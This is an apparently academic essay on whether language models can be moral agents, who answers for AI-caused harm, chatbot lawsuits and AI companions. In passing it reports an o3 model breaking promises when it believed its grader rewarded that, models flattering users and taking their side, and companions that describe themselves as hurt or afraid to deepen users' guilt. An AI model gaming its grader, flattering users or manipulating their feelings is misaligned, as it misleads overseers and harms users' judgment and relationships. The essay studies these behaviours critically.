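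Semler also thinks that language models lack moral reasons. A man who keeps a sexist joke to himself because the women in the room would stop talking to him has a reason, but not a moral one. Semler argues that all of a chatbot's reasons are like this, because feedback from human raters teaches it what people prefer, and it would have learned to give sexist replies if the raters had preferred them.

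That last step doesn't follow. Most people would also have had worse values if everyone around them had rewarded worse behaviour, but how they acquired their values doesn't settle what motivates them now. The relevant question is whether the model refuses the manager because of the tenants or because of an expected reward. The study of o3 suggests that the answer can differ even between stages of one model's training. This partly supports Semler's worry, but the finding concerns one model in coding tasks and isn't a consequence of how all models learn.

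Semler's evidence about moral understanding is even older, from models up to OpenAI's o1. These models made mistakes in long multiplication and often abandoned correct answers when a user raised a bad objection. Models have since become far better at multi-step reasoning, so these failures no longer support a general claim that models cannot reason, and they were never direct evidence about whether a model understands why fraud is wrong.

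### What evidence could settle

Behavioural tests are most informative about whether a model has moral concepts. Testers can ask a model to separate moral rules from conventions, such as which hand to offer in greeting, and to apply a moral concept to cases nobody has written about. If the model recognises a betrayal in an account that contains no moral vocabulary, that is good evidence that it has the concept of betrayal in Semler's sense.

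Tests can also support a claim of moral understanding, if understanding requires only the abilities Hills describes. Testers would explain why one act is wrong, then ask about another with a similar structure but unfamiliar details. They would also need to include misleading explanations, to see whether the model rejects them. High ratings from readers are much weaker evidence. Freire and colleagues stress that such ratings are people's judgments of a model's outputs and do not establish that the model has moral understanding.

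Behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a model responds to moral reasons. Contrast cases can show that it treats fraud and the correction of an error differently, but it might do so to please a grader. To rule that out, researchers could vary what copies of the model believe about the grader, as the o3 study did, or suppress an internal representation of the harm to the tenants and see whether the model still refuses. Even a clear result would show only that the harm influenced the refusal in the right direction. Whether the harm was the model's reason for refusing depends on whether the refusal was an action.

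What counts as evidence that a model acts depends on one's theory of belief. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs if its behaviour fits the right pattern, so a long and varied record of behaviour could be enough. *Representationalists* require internal states that stand for things in the world and guide behaviour, and only evidence from inside the model can establish those. Researchers would want to find a state that works like an intention, persists while the agent does other tasks, and explains its later steps. If Keshet is right, neither this nor any other experimental finding would be enough, because one could still ask whether the state meant anything to the model.

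The dispute about feeling is similar. Researchers may one day have good indicators of whether a system is conscious, but they could not use these to determine whether moral agency requires consciousness. Semler insists that the criteria for agency be testable, since otherwise we could never use them to classify an unfamiliar being. That is a reason to want testable criteria, but agency could still have other requirements. Semler admits that this method will not detect any that nobody can observe.

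Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the officer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the model has all four capacities as Semler describes them. She thinks it equally likely that agency does or doesn't also require feeling, and gives the model a 5 per cent chance of having feelings. If these judgments are independent, the probability that the model is a moral agent is

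0.80 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05) = 0.42.

Now suppose that superb tests raise the first figure from 80 to 99 per cent. The probability becomes

0.99 × 0.525 ≈ 0.52.

No further test of the four capacities could raise her confidence above 52.5 per cent. To become confident, she would need either evidence that the model feels or a good argument that agency doesn't require feeling. Someone who already accepts Semler's argument could reach 99 per cent through such tests. Two careful people could therefore reasonably disagree, from the same test results, about whether to call the model a moral agent, so each should say which account of agency they rely on.

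### The costs of being wrong

If the association treats the model as a moral agent and it isn't one, the manager who ordered a false record may escape blame. Véliz considers this the main practical danger, and adds that punishing a robot would be only for show, since locking up something that doesn't value freedom takes nothing from it. The association may also hand over decisions that a person ought to make. Semler argues in a thesis that this is wrong even if the decisions are reliable, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. For example, if the association used the model to allocate a dry flat, a family could miss out without anyone having decided against them.

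If the association wrongly decides that the model is not a moral agent, engineers may treat its moral objection to backdating records as a fault and retrain it to comply. That would mainly harm the tenants. The association can prevent this without settling whether the model is an agent, because the harm false records do to people is reason enough to let the model keep refusing.

Wrongly denying that a model is a moral agent might also wrong the model. Semler, and Formosa and colleagues, think that a being without consciousness might be a moral agent and yet have no moral status. Such a being could owe us honesty, but we could not harm it, even by wrongly denying its agency. Véliz expects any moral agent to have moral status too, which would make the mistake much more serious. Semler also warns that people have often refused to recognise others as members of the moral community because they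 seemed too different, which is a reason to keep testing models and to treat the present verdict as provisional.

For now, wrongly calling a model a moral agent seems worse than wrongly denying that it is one, because the precautions that protect tenants don't depend on calling it an agent and there is little evidence that current models feel anything. The officer should therefore want strong evidence for all four capacities, and a defensible view about consciousness, before she calls the model a moral agent without qualification. Until then, if she has tried the contrast cases, she can report the more exact finding that the model refuses to change a date when this would cheat the tenants and agrees when it would correct an error.

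Better evidence might one day justify calling a language model a moral agent, but that would not mean the model could take over every job a person does. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that some decisions require more than moral agency, especially those involving relationships or certain kinds of responsibility. For example, a tenant who has to leave her home of thirty years because of damp may reasonably want to hear the news from someone who can feel sorry about it.

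## Who answers for the harm when a model is treated as a moral agent

At eleven at night a tenant writes to the housing association's chatbot because an alarm in her hall keeps beeping four times and pausing. The model replies that the battery is probably low and that she can take it out until morning. Four beeps and a pause usually signal carbon monoxide. A neighbour finds her unconscious the next day, and she spends three weeks in hospital.

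The harm may be the fault of the model, the company that developed it, the association that put it on its website, or perhaps the tenant, who removed the battery. If the model is a moral agent, it seems to belong on this list in its own right, but that follows only if every moral agent can be responsible for what it does.

### Doing wrong without being to blame

Semler thinks that some moral agents cannot deserve blame. Semler calls agents in the weak sense described earlier, which can do wrong, *deontic* moral agents, and calls those that can also deserve blame *responsible* moral agents. Lennie in *Of Mice and Men* is Semler's example of a deontic moral agent who is not a responsible one. He has a serious cognitive impairment and kills without intending to. He knows to some extent that he has done wrong, but Semler does not hold him responsible for it.

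We already distinguish wrongness from blame when we excuse people. If someone forces a man to steal his colleague's dog, we may not blame the man, but he has still wronged his colleague. Semler infers that there could be agents who are never to blame for the wrongs they do. A critic could object that the man's action counts as wrong only because he is someone we normally hold responsible. Semler answers that the capacity to do wrong is simpler than the capacity to bear responsibility, so it would be odd if the first depended on the second.

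Adults tell each other that a child's punch was wrong even when no child is listening, and they say the same about what psychopaths do, though they don't expect to teach psychopaths anything. This counts against another possible objection, that we call the punch wrong only to teach the child not to do it again, and it seems the stronger defence of the distinction.

Semler holds that current systems can neither do wrong nor be responsible for it, because they lack the mental states that action requires. A future model with intentions and moral concepts could in principle do wrong, but to be responsible, it would also have to respond to moral reasons and understand morality. Models may acquire these capacities in an unusual order. A child has intentions long before she can explain what is wrong with fraud, whereas a language model can explain it well even though it is doubtful whether the model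 intends anything.

The late version of o3 broke promises when it believed its grader rewarded doing so, which suggests what an intermediate case might look like. If its behaviour had counted as action, the model might have resembled Semler's psychopath, who knows a moral rule but does not treat it as a reason. Breaking the promise would then have been wrong, but the model would not have been to blame.

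### What holding someone responsible involves

If a human adviser had told the tenant to remove the battery, she could demand an explanation, blame him, expect an apology, claim compensation and ask his employer to discipline him. These responses usually go together, but some make more sense than others when the adviser is a model.

She can ask the model for an explanation, though its answer may not describe what produced the advice. Engineers can investigate the model more thoroughly than they could a person. They can send the same message a thousand times, change "four beeps" to "one beep", and see how often the advice changes. The result would explain the model's behaviour, but the model would not have answered for what it did.

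It is hard to decide what to blame when a model runs as many copies. Suppose the engineers find that the model gives the dangerous reply three times in a hundred. The copy that answered the tenant was then no worse than the copies that told other people to get out and call for help. If the model deserves blame at all, the blame belongs to that whole version, which raises the question of why somebody released a version that failed so often.

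Someone who apologises also commits to doing better. The association can make that commitment and keep it. A model can easily write an apology, but it cannot guarantee what it will tell the next tenant, because other people control its training and instructions.

Sanctions make sense as a way to change behaviour. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) discusses the suggestion that people could censure or reprogram a harmful system without blaming it. Retraining could correct every copy of a model at once, which no punishment of a person can do, but it is more like recalling a faulty alarm than imprisoning someone. Even withdrawing the model can be reversed if the company keeps the file.

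The model could help repair the harm by finding and warning everyone who received the same advice, but it could not pay the tenant's lost wages because it owns nothing.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that such limits do not depend on how capable a model is. In Fenoglio's view, making a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences. No benchmark can show that a model is in that position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put it there.

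Accountability depends partly on having the standing to make or answer claims, so a better model would not automatically be more accountable. But a society can wrongly deny someone that standing. The law in Huckleberry Finn's home town gave Jim almost none, yet he could keep or break a promise. His exclusion was a mistake about what he was, so accountability must also depend on capacities.

### The responsibility gap

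In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a *responsibility gap*. In his view, people are responsible only for what they could foresee or control, and the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine is "in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behavior" (quoted in Behdadi and Munthe). The machine cannot bear the blame either, so nobody is responsible for the harm.

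The obvious reply is that developers and deployers chose to release the model and could have predicted that some of its answers would be dangerous, even if they could not have predicted this answer to this tenant. Suppose a developer knows that one safety answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and that users ask a million safety questions a month. It should expect about 100 dangerous answers a month. Not knowing who will receive them doesn't excuse the developer, just as not knowing whom he will hit doesn't excuse a man who drops bricks from a roof.

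The reply is weaker when people have taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose the association had tested hundreds of questions about alarms with the fire service, and the failure came from a quirk nobody could have been expected to find. Calling its staff reckless would be unfair, and the tenant's injury might be nobody's fault.

The injured person could still receive compensation without anyone being found to blame. Under *strict product liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody proves that it was careless. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues report in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) that EU rules apply this principle to AI products released from 9 December 2026, while no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI. They cite a California judge's 1944 argument that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost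 among its customers.

Semler's narrower definition of the gap requires an agent that can do wrong but cannot be responsible for it. If an adult puts a child in charge of welfare payments and the child distributes them unfairly, the adult is to blame for the appointment, but nobody is fully to blame for the unfair distribution. There is no such gap if a bank manager puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe takes the money. Giraffes cannot steal, so there is no theft to answer for, and the manager can answer for wrongly appointing the giraffe.

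On this account, current models create no responsibility gap, because what they do is not morally wrong. The tenant's injury results from human decisions, bad luck or both. Treating the model as a deontic moral agent would add a wrong that nobody could fully answer for.

Treating a model as a moral agent would also make it harder for people to take over responsibility for the harm it causes. Some philosophers suggest that a person could agree in advance to answer for what a machine does. Behdadi and Munthe object that, if blame depends on what an agent deserves, one person's offer to take responsibility cannot reduce what another moral agent deserves. This objection does not apply if the machine is a tool. Anyone who wants developers to answer for their models therefore has a reason to be careful about calling the models moral agents.

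### Which practices should a model take part in?

Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far artificial systems should take part in these practices, instead of which properties the systems have. They came to this proposal by reviewing the debate about artificial moral agents, where they found that participants often meant different things by the term and that their disagreements gave little practical guidance. They would weigh the likely benefits and dangers of including a system, and the answer could be a matter of degree. The ideas they discuss include treating machines like dogs that people breed and train for particular tasks, and extending responsibility gradually, as we do with children.

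The proposal works fairly well for the faulty advice about the alarm. The association should include the model in its investigation, because repeated trials will help find the fault. It should not substitute the model's apology for its own, since the tenant needs a commitment from someone who can keep it. It should send questions about alarms to a person until the engineers have fixed the problem. It should not assign part of the fault to the model if this would reduce what the tenant can recover. The association can make these decisions without a theory of intentionality.

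The proposal is less helpful if the tenant asks who *deserves* blame. Behdadi and Munthe recognise that if social benefits were enough to justify holding a machine responsible, they might also justify holding infants responsible. They also describe a *demarcation problem*, in which a rule that excludes machines from these practices may also exclude some people who belong in them.

The model's properties also matter here, because whether the association should accept the model's explanation depends on how well the model can report what influenced its advice. Behdadi and Munthe are right that we can settle many practical matters before we agree about moral agency, but we cannot settle all of them without knowing what the model can do.

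### When people blame the AI

People already blame AI systems. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The story involved only the user and the AI, so the experiment did not measure how much people would have blamed the developer.

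In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) found in three studies that people were more likely to blame an AI when they saw it as having a mind, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak connection. The fault people assigned to an AI correlated at only 0.12 and 0.11 with the agency and experience they attributed to AI. The results may differ because Nguyen and colleagues asked about the agency and experience of the systems participants used in daily life, not the ones in the stories.

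Nguyen and colleagues also examined who gets the blame when the AI cannot bear it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 people in the main analysis, 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One participant assigned 65 per cent of the fault to an AI that had deleted a business's data, and saw no reason to blame the deploying company separately because it wasn't directly involved in the deletion.

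The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Three participants who had started with identical percentages changed them in very different ways.

| Allocation of fault (%) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three participants at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
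| Second participant, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. The second increased everyone's share roughly in proportion, and the third moved blame towards the victim and the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced her damages by her share of the fault, she could recover $90,000 under the first allocation but only $75,000 under the third.

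In 73 per cent of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who merely scaled up the other shares, as the second participant did. Allowing for this lowers the proportion to 27 per cent. Some of the remaining changes could be participants simply changing their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still included. Even so, the results give a victim good reason to worry about a jury that blames the AI.

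People may also blame AI selectively. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants. In the first, people imagined that they or someone called Alex had chosen an assertive driving mode for a Tesla, which then hit a pedestrian. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated themselves −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also attributed more agency to the car when they imagined owning it.

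That difference is small, but the second study found a larger one. Participants imagined that they or someone called Riley had consulted an AI adviser called Delphi, then kept $8 out of $10 and given a stranger $2. When Delphi had called the split ethical, participants judged themselves less harshly (−11.6) than Riley (−20.8). When Delphi had called it unethical, they judged themselves more harshly (−18.2) than Riley (−12.9). Participants therefore seemed to treat Delphi's approval as an excuse for their own selfishness but not for Riley's.

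Dong and Bocian conclude that people attribute responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. This is plausible, but neither study directly measured how responsible participants thought the AI was. The first measured the car's perceived agency, and the second varied whether Delphi agreed with the choice. If participants had transferred responsibility to Delphi whenever it approved, they should also have been more lenient towards Riley, but they were harsher, so the bias seems to lie in whom they allowed to use the AI as an excuse.

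The excuse may not be unique to AI either. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), selfish advice made selfish people seem less responsible and their advisers more responsible. Participants would not pay more to punish someone who had followed selfish advice from an AI than someone who had followed it from a human.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Lawyers suing over harm from chatbots name companies and people as defendants. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, alleging that intimate conversations with the company's chatbots had led to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The parties settled, so the case ended without a verdict on who was responsible (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Character.AI entered bankruptcy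 in October 2026 and is seeking a buyer.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the suicide of Adam Raine, a California teenager. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with others against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) adds that the judge paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

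The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases against OpenAI rely on established ideas about defective products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises their claim that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because, among other things, it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. If they are right, they can hold OpenAI liable without showing that ChatGPT is a moral agent.

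The first half of Matthias's argument appears in court. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a claim in a separate case about a shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI does not need the second half, about whether the machine can bear blame, because it can defeat the claim without identifying another culprit.

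How far that defence succeeds may depend on how specifically a company must foresee a harm. In another case over a death, Judge Seeborg said that liability for failing to warn depends on the particular risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports. On that approach, it would matter whether the developer of the housing association's model knew that the model gave bad advice about alarms. Knowing that models sometimes make mistakes might not be enough to make the developer liable.

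### Legal personhood and human responsibility

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, October 2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes how human responsibility could be obscured. People who see a system as an agent or a person may excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided", or follow its recommendations without checking them.

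The best reply is that making someone a legal person does not excuse everyone else. An employee is a legal person and a moral agent, yet an employer often has to pay for the harm an employee does at work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two shares, which took the employer past the state's 60 per cent threshold and made it liable for everything the victim was entitled to recover. If courts treated the housing association's model the same way, any fault that a jury assigned to it would pass to the association, and the tenant would bear none of it.

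This reply shows that personhood need not weaken human responsibility. It also identifies a real problem with the present arrangement, since the jurors who moved blame to the victim did so after learning that the AI was *not* a legal person. But the tenant's protection comes from the rule about employers, and lawmakers could apply a similar rule to AI without making it a person, by requiring the deployer to bear whatever share a jury would have given the machine.

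Without a rule to protect victims, legal personhood for a model could leave them worse off. If the model itself could be liable, a developer might give it a small fund and leave victims to claim against that. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting a victim recover her full entitlement from any company or user who deployed or used the AI without reasonable care, so that she doesn't have to depend on the party with the least money.

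Behdadi and Munthe lean the other way for a moral reason. They think it is better to treat some things as moral agents when they are not than to exclude a real moral agent. That precaution would be sensible if wrongly including something did little harm, but the jurors' decisions suggest that some of that harm could fall on victims. The association can pay the tenant's claim itself and still take the possibility of moral agency seriously by continuing to investigate the model's capabilities.

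## Language models as companions

The jurors who divided fault between an AI and its victims knew the AI only from a short written case. Many other people talk to an AI every day, and some give it a name and tell it about their marriages. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designers intended. This definition covers Replika, an app that its makers present as a digital partner, and ChatGPT when someone uses it for company.

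*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if everyone without such a friendship had used AI as a companion, almost four in five companion users would still have had one. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both. Few were enthusiastic about the relationship, and in most countries users were more likely to rate its quality as medium than as high or low.

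Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 4,031 adult American internet users for *The Rise of AI Companions* and found that 27 per cent used AI for emotional or social purposes, from amusement to company when they felt lonely. The figure was 38 per cent among people aged 30 to 49 and 14 per cent among those aged 65 or over. Of these companion users, 31 per cent (roughly one in twelve American internet users) considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15 per cent called the relationship "more complicated", according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which ran the survey.

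People can call a chatbot a friend without considering it a moral agent, just as they call their dogs friends without expecting them to keep a promise. But 43 per cent of the companion users also felt that AI understood them as a person, and someone who feels understood may easily come to feel cared for.

### From attentive replies to loyalty

Suppose that Owen, who moved to a new town after his divorce, has talked every night for a year to a language model companion he has named Nell. He gets questions about how he is managing the stairs after his knee operation, and he takes them for care. When he describes a quarrel with his brother over who should pay for their mother's funeral, he gets a reply that he is in the right, which he takes for the moral approval of someone who has thought about it. He also takes the year of nightly answers for loyalty.

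Because of these beliefs, he lets Nell settle his disagreements and comes home early from a weekend away so that Nell won't be left alone. When the company replaces the underlying model and the replies become less warm, he feels that Nell has abandoned him.

Owen is treating Nell as a moral agent throughout, because care and loyalty involve motives and commitments, and moral approval involves judgment. No study described here has followed people through the whole sequence. Experiments support some of the steps, while the evidence for others comes from what users have posted online.

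In *Who Will Care for Us Tomorrow?*, Safronov (2026) argues that users come to see a companion as caring because its replies are predictable. Users experience this predictability as reliability, and because steady behaviour among people usually goes with attention and concern, they read it as a sign of care. They then attribute the care to the companion as a whole rather than to particular replies, crediting it first with intentions and finally with moral significance. Safronov thinks this happens whether or not the system feels anything, and regards it as a stable effect of long interaction rather than an error of perception.

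Safronov interprets other people's research and presents no new data. "Moral significance" is also a loose term, which could mean moral agency, moral status or both. Predictability can't be enough by itself, because a boiler is more predictable than any chatbot and nobody thinks a boiler cares. Predictability probably matters only when the replies are also about the user, as Nell's are about Owen's knee.

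*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) provides some evidence about who forms such attributions. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished. Participants rated how far they credited Replika with consciousness, agency, experience and human likeness. People who had said on the first day that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to credited it with more of these qualities (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness on the first day showed almost no correlation (0.03). On this evidence, Owen is more likely to see a mind in Nell if he wants company than if he is merely lonely. However, the questions did not cover care or loyalty, and some participants also credited the word games with mental states.

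### Agreement and moral approval

We have learned most from experiments about what happens when a model takes the user's side. Excessive agreement or flattery is called *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The 2025 version of the paper describes a test with 2,000 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models disagreed with the readers in 51 per cent of cases. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may flatter more or less.

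The 2025 version also reports two preregistered experiments on how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 participants read about a quarrel, imagined being the person asking for advice, and read either a flattering or a critical reply. Those who read the flattering reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, was 1.45 points (28 per cent) lower.

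In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. The flattering model left them about one point more convinced that they were right, and 0.49 points (10 per cent) less willing to make repairs. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

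Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, so we don't know how many apologies went unmade, and they deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts. Everyone in these two experiments received either flattery or criticism. Without a group that received no advice, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them conciliatory. In an interview with Stanford University (2026), Cheng worried that people would lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, which is a reasonable conjecture but not one that researchers can test with a single conversation.

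The experiments also do not show that participants mistook agreement for moral approval. The first experiment varied whether the replies sounded human-like or machine-like, and flattery had its effect in both styles. Accounting for participants' attitudes towards AI made almost no difference. In an exploratory analysis, the flattering model's replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Owen may stop considering his brother's side simply because the text leaves it out, and a self-help book that never mentioned brothers could have the same effect. Flattery would therefore probably still harm him if he thought of Nell as only a program.

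An experiment could measure how much the attribution adds to the effect of flattery. Researchers would tell half the participants that a companion considers what is right before it answers, and the other half that it is a program with no views of its own. They would then randomly give participants in each half either flattering or critical replies. Suppose flattery lowered willingness to make repairs by 0.49 points in the first half. If the drop was the same in the second half, the attribution added nothing. If the drop there was only 0.10 points, the remaining 0.39 depended on what people believed about the companion.

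Researchers have observed people deferring to language models, but why they do so is less clear. Safronov cites research by Sharma and colleagues on real conversations with Claude, in which users asked the model who was right in a dispute or whether their conduct was morally acceptable. Some copied messages it had drafted for them almost word for word. But people can defer to a system without thinking it is wise or kind, as they do when they follow a satnav. Among the ChatGPT users described earlier, willingness to take advice was associated with attributing reasoning to the model, not with attributing feelings to it. If the same is true of companions, Owen defers to Nell because he thinks Nell's judgment is good, and his belief that Nell loves him may have little effect.

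### Guilt and betrayal

Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who wrote on Reddit in about 2022, "I know this is an AI, a program", but explained that the companion had become real to them. The user had realised that its existence seemed to depend on their conversations. They worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it, and had avoided speaking to it since. Other Replika users have reported guilt and shame at deleting a companion or leaving it idle. Some companions have made these feelings worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid.

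This guilt depends mostly on the user attributing moral status to the companion, not moral agency. A child who forgets to feed a goldfish feels guilty because the fish can suffer, without thinking that the fish acts for moral reasons. Owen would be attributing agency to Nell if he felt that he owed it something in return for a year of loyalty. Some users plausibly feel this, but the posts that Knox and colleagues quote are about harm to the companion. In either case, someone who really believed that a companion was only a program would have no reason to feel guilty about deleting it.

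Knox and colleagues treat such guilt as part of a larger pattern. They link possible causes, such as a company's wish to keep people using its product, to traits of the companion, and link those traits to harms, such as reduced autonomy or worse relationships with other people. One trait is the lack of a natural ending. Human friends move away or lose touch, but a companion can remain available indefinitely, so a user who wants to stop has to choose to leave. They analyse three other traits in detail: a company can discontinue a companion, and a companion can behave like an anxious partner or make users feel protective. They briefly mention fourteen others.

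A trait counts as harmful only if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Under the second comparison, a companion could do someone good overall and still harm them, if a slightly different design would have done the same good without making them feel guilty. Knox and colleagues present most of the causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

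In the best-known case of a company changing a companion, Replika's developers removed erotic role play without warning in February 2023. Users on Reddit complained that their companions had also lost their warmth. When the company later restored some of what it had removed, many said that they no longer had the same companion. One person wrote that their companion had been the only one they talked to. Safronov argues that these users experienced loss and even betrayal, whereas people who thought of Replika as a tool would have seen a change to a product.

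The posts show that some people were badly hurt, but not how common this was, because people who post about a loss are not a representative sample of users. The posts also don't show that users blamed the companion. According to Safronov, users directed their ethical complaints at the company, which had in fact made the decision. One Reddit commenter, quoted in the title of a 2024 study by Hanson and Bolthouse, was angry about a product and compared the change to removing guns or cars from *Grand Theft Auto*.

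Owen could grieve for Nell while knowing exactly what had happened, as people grieve for a house destroyed by fire. Losing his only regular conversation would hurt whatever he believed about it. Attributing the loss to a choice by Nell would add a feeling of rejection, and perhaps some shame at not having been worth staying for.

Manzini and colleagues judge whether a relationship between a person and an AI assistant is appropriate by the standards of good relationships between people, which involve benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. One risk they describe is that a user may come to depend on an assistant when no one has adequately committed to meeting the user's needs. This describes the Replika case well, because even a user with no false beliefs about the companion could have been depending on a company that had promised nothing.

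### Loneliness and dependence

A short experiment on quarrels won't show whether companions damage people's social lives over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

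Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The largest coefficient was for emotional dependence (0.10 on a five-point scale), compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose month was going badly for other reasons may have talked longer, so this part of the study does not show that using the chatbot caused the loneliness.

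On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain these changes. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The results may not apply to someone who spends whole evenings with a companion. A study of this size would also be unlikely to detect harms as rare as the deaths in the lawsuits described earlier.

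Guingrich and Graziano compared people who chatted with Replika to people who played word games and found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. Those who used Replika reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not at the end. With only 78 people in the chatbot group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Fang and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the chatbot. Those who saw it as a friend reported more dependence on it and less contact with people, and those who trusted it more were also more dependent on it. But participants who thought it recognised and showed concern for their feelings reported more contact with people. We would expect the opposite if attributing care to a chatbot generally led people to withdraw from human company.

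These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers asked about beliefs only at the end of the month. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot may start calling it a friend because that is less embarrassing than calling it a habit. To find out whether the belief causes the dependence, researchers would have to change the belief and see whether the dependence also changes.

### Comfort, and knowing that it is fiction

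Newsday reports that half of the companion users in the Elon University survey said that talking to AI made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. This is weak evidence of lasting benefit, since alcohol also makes many people feel better temporarily. But temporary relief still has some value, especially for a person who has nobody to call in the middle of the night.

Some of the benefit may depend on the attribution. In the Replika experiment, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported a more positive effect on their relationships with family and friends. The correlation was 0.61 after one week and 0.71 after three. However, seeing Replika as human-like was not significantly related to scores on a separate questionnaire about social health. Perhaps people who enjoyed the conversations rated everything about them generously, including how human Replika seemed and how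 much it had helped.

A defender of AI companions can reply that the worry about false attribution underestimates users, because they know they are taking part in a kind of fiction. A woman who cries when a character dies in a novel hasn't mistaken him for a real man, and she doesn't need a warning that he is fictional. Safronov acknowledges a similar view, that users can be emotionally involved with an AI while still treating it as a tool.

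This is probably true of many users. The survey category included people who were only amusing themselves, and most companion users did not say that their chatbot was a friend. But the Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI" still felt unable to go back to the companion as before, so knowing that something is a program does not always stop people from acting as though it could suffer.

Unlike novels, companions also give advice about the user's own life. Owen may enjoy Nell's affection as fiction, but if he refuses to pay his share of the funeral because Nell agreed that his brother was being unreasonable about it, the consequences for his brother are real. The defence of companions as fiction therefore works better for affection than for moral advice.

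### What could change the attribution

A company could regularly remind users that their companion is not human. This would help anyone who had been misled into thinking it was, but most of the attributions described here don't depend on that mistake. Owen knows that Nell isn't human, but he still believes that Nell cares about him and has judged his quarrel fairly. People also readily believe that a dog cares about them. A reminder that a companion has no feelings would address Owen's belief more directly, though it might also reduce the comfort some users get.

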